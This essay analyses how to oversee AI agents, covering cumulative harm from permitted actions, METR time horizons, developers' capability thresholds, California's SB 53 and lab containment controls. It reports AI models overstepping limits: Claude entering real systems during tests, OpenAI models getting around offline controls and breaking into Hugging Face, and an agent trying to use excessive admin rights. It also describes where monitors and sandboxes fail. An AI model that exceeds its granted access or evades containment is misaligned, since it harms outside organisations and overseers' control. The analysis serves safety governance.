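A list of permissions covers actions one at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each allowed. Suppose the dental clinic's agent wrongly records that there are no gloves left and orders €100 worth every working day. After 20 days, the clinic has €2,000 worth of gloves it doesn't need, although every order was within the limit. IMDA gives a similar example, in which an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are too large or too small in later steps.

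A sequence of permitted actions can also leak information. If the clinic lets the agent read the appointment list to predict demand and also lets it email suppliers, the agent can send patients' names to a supplier without exceeding either permission. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions could leave out harmful combinations of ordinary actions, because its study classified customers' actions one at a time.

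Banning every harmful sequence of actions is impractical. An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them in 3.2 million ways in five steps, and whether a given sequence is harmful can change from day to day. The available safeguards therefore restrict totals, the movement of data or the division of tasks.

A limit on the total is the easiest to enforce. If the clinic allowed €300 a month for gloves, the repeated orders would stop on the fourth day. This works for money, messages and deleted files, which software can count, but not for something like a gradual loss of patients' trust.

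To address the leak, software can check each of the agent's actions against rules about where information may go, a method by Kravchenko and colleagues which Salerno and colleagues summarise. Once the agent had read the appointment list, the software could block it from emailing anyone outside the clinic until a person approved. But many harmless emails would also have to wait, and if approval requests became frequent, the manager might start approving them without reading them.

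Dividing tasks is an old defence against fraud. NIST's list of security controls includes separation of duties, which stops one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. The clinic could have one agent choose suppliers and another pay them. That would help if an attacker took over one of the agents, but it would help less with mistakes, since two agents running the same model may misread the same catalogue in the same way.

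An automatic reviewer can also compare an action with the original request. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action. But the 89% catch rate was measured on commands that were clearly dangerous by themselves, and the rate for harm spread over 20 ordinary steps could be much lower.

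People may be better at judging a whole plan than a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take an action. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, and an agent may depart from a plan after approval. Still, a manager who sees "order gloves every day this month" is much more likely to notice the problem than one who sees a single order for €100.

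If all of these measures fail, the only protection left is the ability to undo the result. Lemkin got his database back because a usable copy existed. The clinic can back up its stock list every night and buy from suppliers that accept returns. Neither would help once the patients' names had gone to a supplier, because the clinic could only ask the supplier to delete them.

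## Frontier AI measured by the human work it can do

A company that trains a model can't know every permission customers will later give it. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, therefore measure what a model can do, often in terms of human work. They define "artificial general intelligence", "time horizon" and "capability threshold" rather than "autonomy". Capability thresholds matter most in practice, because crossing one can require stronger security or a halt to development.

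### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain "highly autonomous". The rest of the definition sets a very high threshold for replacing human work and doesn't depend on what the system is permitted to do. A system that could outperform people at most of this work would presumably qualify even if OpenAI kept it on an isolated computer and staff read every answer before using it.

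"Most" is hard to measure because the charter doesn't specify whether to count occupations or wages. A system might outperform people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations might account for only 40% of wages.

One of OpenAI's promises does depend on the definition. If another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI. In those principles, titled *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further.

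### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's researchers, discusses a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model might finish a task of that length in minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long it can run unsupervised.

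METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the time for some of the longest tasks.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

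chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and k equal to 1 succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A payroll office that needs 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks of less than five minutes, so the eight-hour horizon greatly overstates what the office can delegate. The horizon also understates what a patient attacker might achieve, because an attacker can usually try again after failing. With ten independent attempts at a 32-hour task, the chance of at least one success is 89%.

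*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for a manager's or a lawyer's work, even if the task takes the same number of hours.

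Estimates of long time horizons are also uncertain. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks available at the time. The same evidence could have been used to cover or exempt that model under a safety rule that took effect at 24 hours.

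Some critics doubt that any such score can show how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models, but that a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. This objection is weaker for time horizons than for most scores, because hours of human work mean something outside the test. It still applies to claims about progress, since going from one hour to two may be much easier than going from 16 to 32. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises how people use the results, which they often cite as a sign that models will soon replace a large share of office workers.

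### AI research done by the companies' own models

Developers pay particular attention to AI research, because models that speed it up could leave less time to make their successors safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a public benchmark in which models try to reproduce published research. Their scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. But the company acknowledges that such benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

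In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, so "led" describes who did the work, not who had the authority to decide. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is too high if they tend to overrate a similar model's contribution. Staff could check this by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

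The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time regardless of results, so four agents that each spend eight hours on the same bug add four workdays even if three of the attempts are useless.

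OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

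For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such exclusions can greatly change the success rate. For example, if agents attempt 1,000 tasks, 200 have an uncertain outcome, and 368 of the other 800 succeed, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 57%. Tasks could also count as successful when people had helped. Over the six months to the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

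METR assessed Anthropic from the outside in November. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the basis for METR's judgment.

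People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning accounts for very little of what OpenAI's agents write. The researchers keep formal authority over the work, but they may lose some effective authority if agents increasingly choose which problems in a training run to report and how to describe the results.

### Capability thresholds in safety policies

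OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses measures of this kind as triggers. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The last two are closest to measures of human work. In the version published in April 2025, they are roughly as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Equals a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
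| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Can attack many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Main consequence | Strong security, and no deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Safeguards during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

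The phrase "without human intervention" in the Critical threshold refers to what a model is able to do. A model can meet this condition even if OpenAI never lets it act without approval. OpenAI rates its own models. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Other developers have used similar thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy included one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so that threshold may no longer apply. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set a level for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

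These thresholds are further apart than they may seem. An entry-level researcher can run experiments that someone else chose, while a whole team also has to choose them. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is at most about three times as fast as in a period partly after 2024, which would probably not meet that threshold.

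OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability threshold can affect a model's development before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names this evidence as one of two developments behind the company's new safeguards. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of that lost computing power, so the threshold slowed work on Astra but hardly reduced total training.

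### Capability, access and stakes

Permissions can change much faster than a developer can test a model. This is the best argument for capability thresholds, and it also supports early testing under a replacement definition. If a model lacks the ability to attack a well-defended network, giving it a terminal does not create that ability. Testing what a model could do with broad access therefore gives some idea of the worst that a later change in permissions could cause.

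The possibility of theft makes the argument stronger, because the developer's approval steps and spending limits no longer apply to a stolen model, and the thief decides what it may do. This is a good reason to give a highly capable model strong security even if it only answers questions today. A model may also gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

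The objection is that a capability score doesn't measure access, supervision or stakes. Suppose a hospital uses one model both to suggest titles for staff newsletters and to change drug doses in patients' records without review. The model's time horizon is the same in both uses, but only the second can kill someone. A much weaker model with the same access to the records could be just as dangerous, because entering a wrong dose doesn't require the ability to complete a 27-hour project.

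Capability is a sensible trigger for duties to protect a model from theft and test it before release. It is a poor basis for decisions about a particular use, because a regulator then needs to know which systems the model can reach and who can stop it. A policy based only on capability will also overlook a weak model with access to drug doses.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk", not "autonomy", and the definition includes what a model does as well as what it knows. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three things:

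- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item is close to an authority definition, because it depends on whether people are effectively in control. Unlike the Pentagon's test, it can apply to a model that has no permission to act, which is useful because a company can't escape it by showing that its rules prohibited the attack.

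The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. They must also regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act doesn't require human approval for any particular action.

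OpenAI covers these legal duties and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own approach, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would therefore exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

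### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

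The models' formal authority covered only simulated targets, but they entered a real organisation's systems because the connection allowed it and they were capable of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

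Capability thresholds would have drawn some attention to these tests. A developer that expects a model to be good at hacking has a reason to build a stronger barrier around it, and the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. But developers run such tests partly to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so safeguards that depend on the result may come too late for the test itself. Even a perfect capability score would not have revealed that the connection was open.

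An audit of actual access would probably have revealed the internet connection. Before each test, a harmless program could try to reach an outside address that the company controls, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. At one minute each, checking 500 test environments would take a little over eight hours, and software could do most of the work. The audit would have to test the connection itself, because the instructions and the partner's description both described a simulation without internet access. Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) drew a similar lesson about operational controls and access management.

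Checking for internet access afterwards was much harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this scan flagged and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The search was thorough, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models.

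Two other incidents show where an access audit would fall short. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had connected it deliberately, so an audit would have found exactly the access they intended. They needed limits on which sites the model could affect, or someone watching who could stop it in time. In OpenAI's July incident, the models got around controls that were supposed to keep them offline. A simple connection check before the test might have found no problem. Capability mattered more in that case, because the controls had to withstand models that were looking for a way around them.

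The conduct in all of these cases is of a kind SB 53 describes, since breaking into a real system without effective supervision can be a cyberattack whatever the model's instructions. But none of the incidents is known to have caused harm close to the Act's threshold. The Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, so that category fits them poorly. A developer could therefore have a warning as clear as these and probably not have to report it to California, though its assessment of internal risks should take the warning into account.

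### OpenAI's containment changes

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its environment's network controls. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

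On 18 November the company described its revised controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site that published 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) summarises them by stage:

| Stage | Access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | The model's training to behave as intended, software that blocks dangerous actions, and monitoring |
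| Public release | Whatever customers connect | The same training and blocking software, with investigations afterwards |

A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, three layers separate the model from the internet: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that isolates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these layers so that staff can fix weaknesses. The company monitors everything its frontier models generate in research. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job.

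A central system called Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. Because the stop doesn't depend on code that individual researchers write, a badly configured experiment is less likely to keep running.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule orders the stop. If staff had given that order as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have stopped less than 16 minutes after its first successful query, instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes after it. Even 35 seconds can be a long time for software. If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before they stopped. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, and it cites such large research projects as one reason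 for strict containment.

The company's other reasons are that models in research haven't finished their safety training and take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Both would justify containment even for a model below the Critical threshold. OpenAI also treats the move to internal use as a major change in risk. The model's capability may be exactly the same, but it can now read staff messages and affect the systems the company runs on. Before the move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor.

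OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for developers to justify any frontier reinforcement learning run in structured safety documents before it goes ahead. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. A useful safety case for the tests in Anthropic's incidents would have needed the capability results and a record showing that an attempt to reach the internet from inside each environment had failed.
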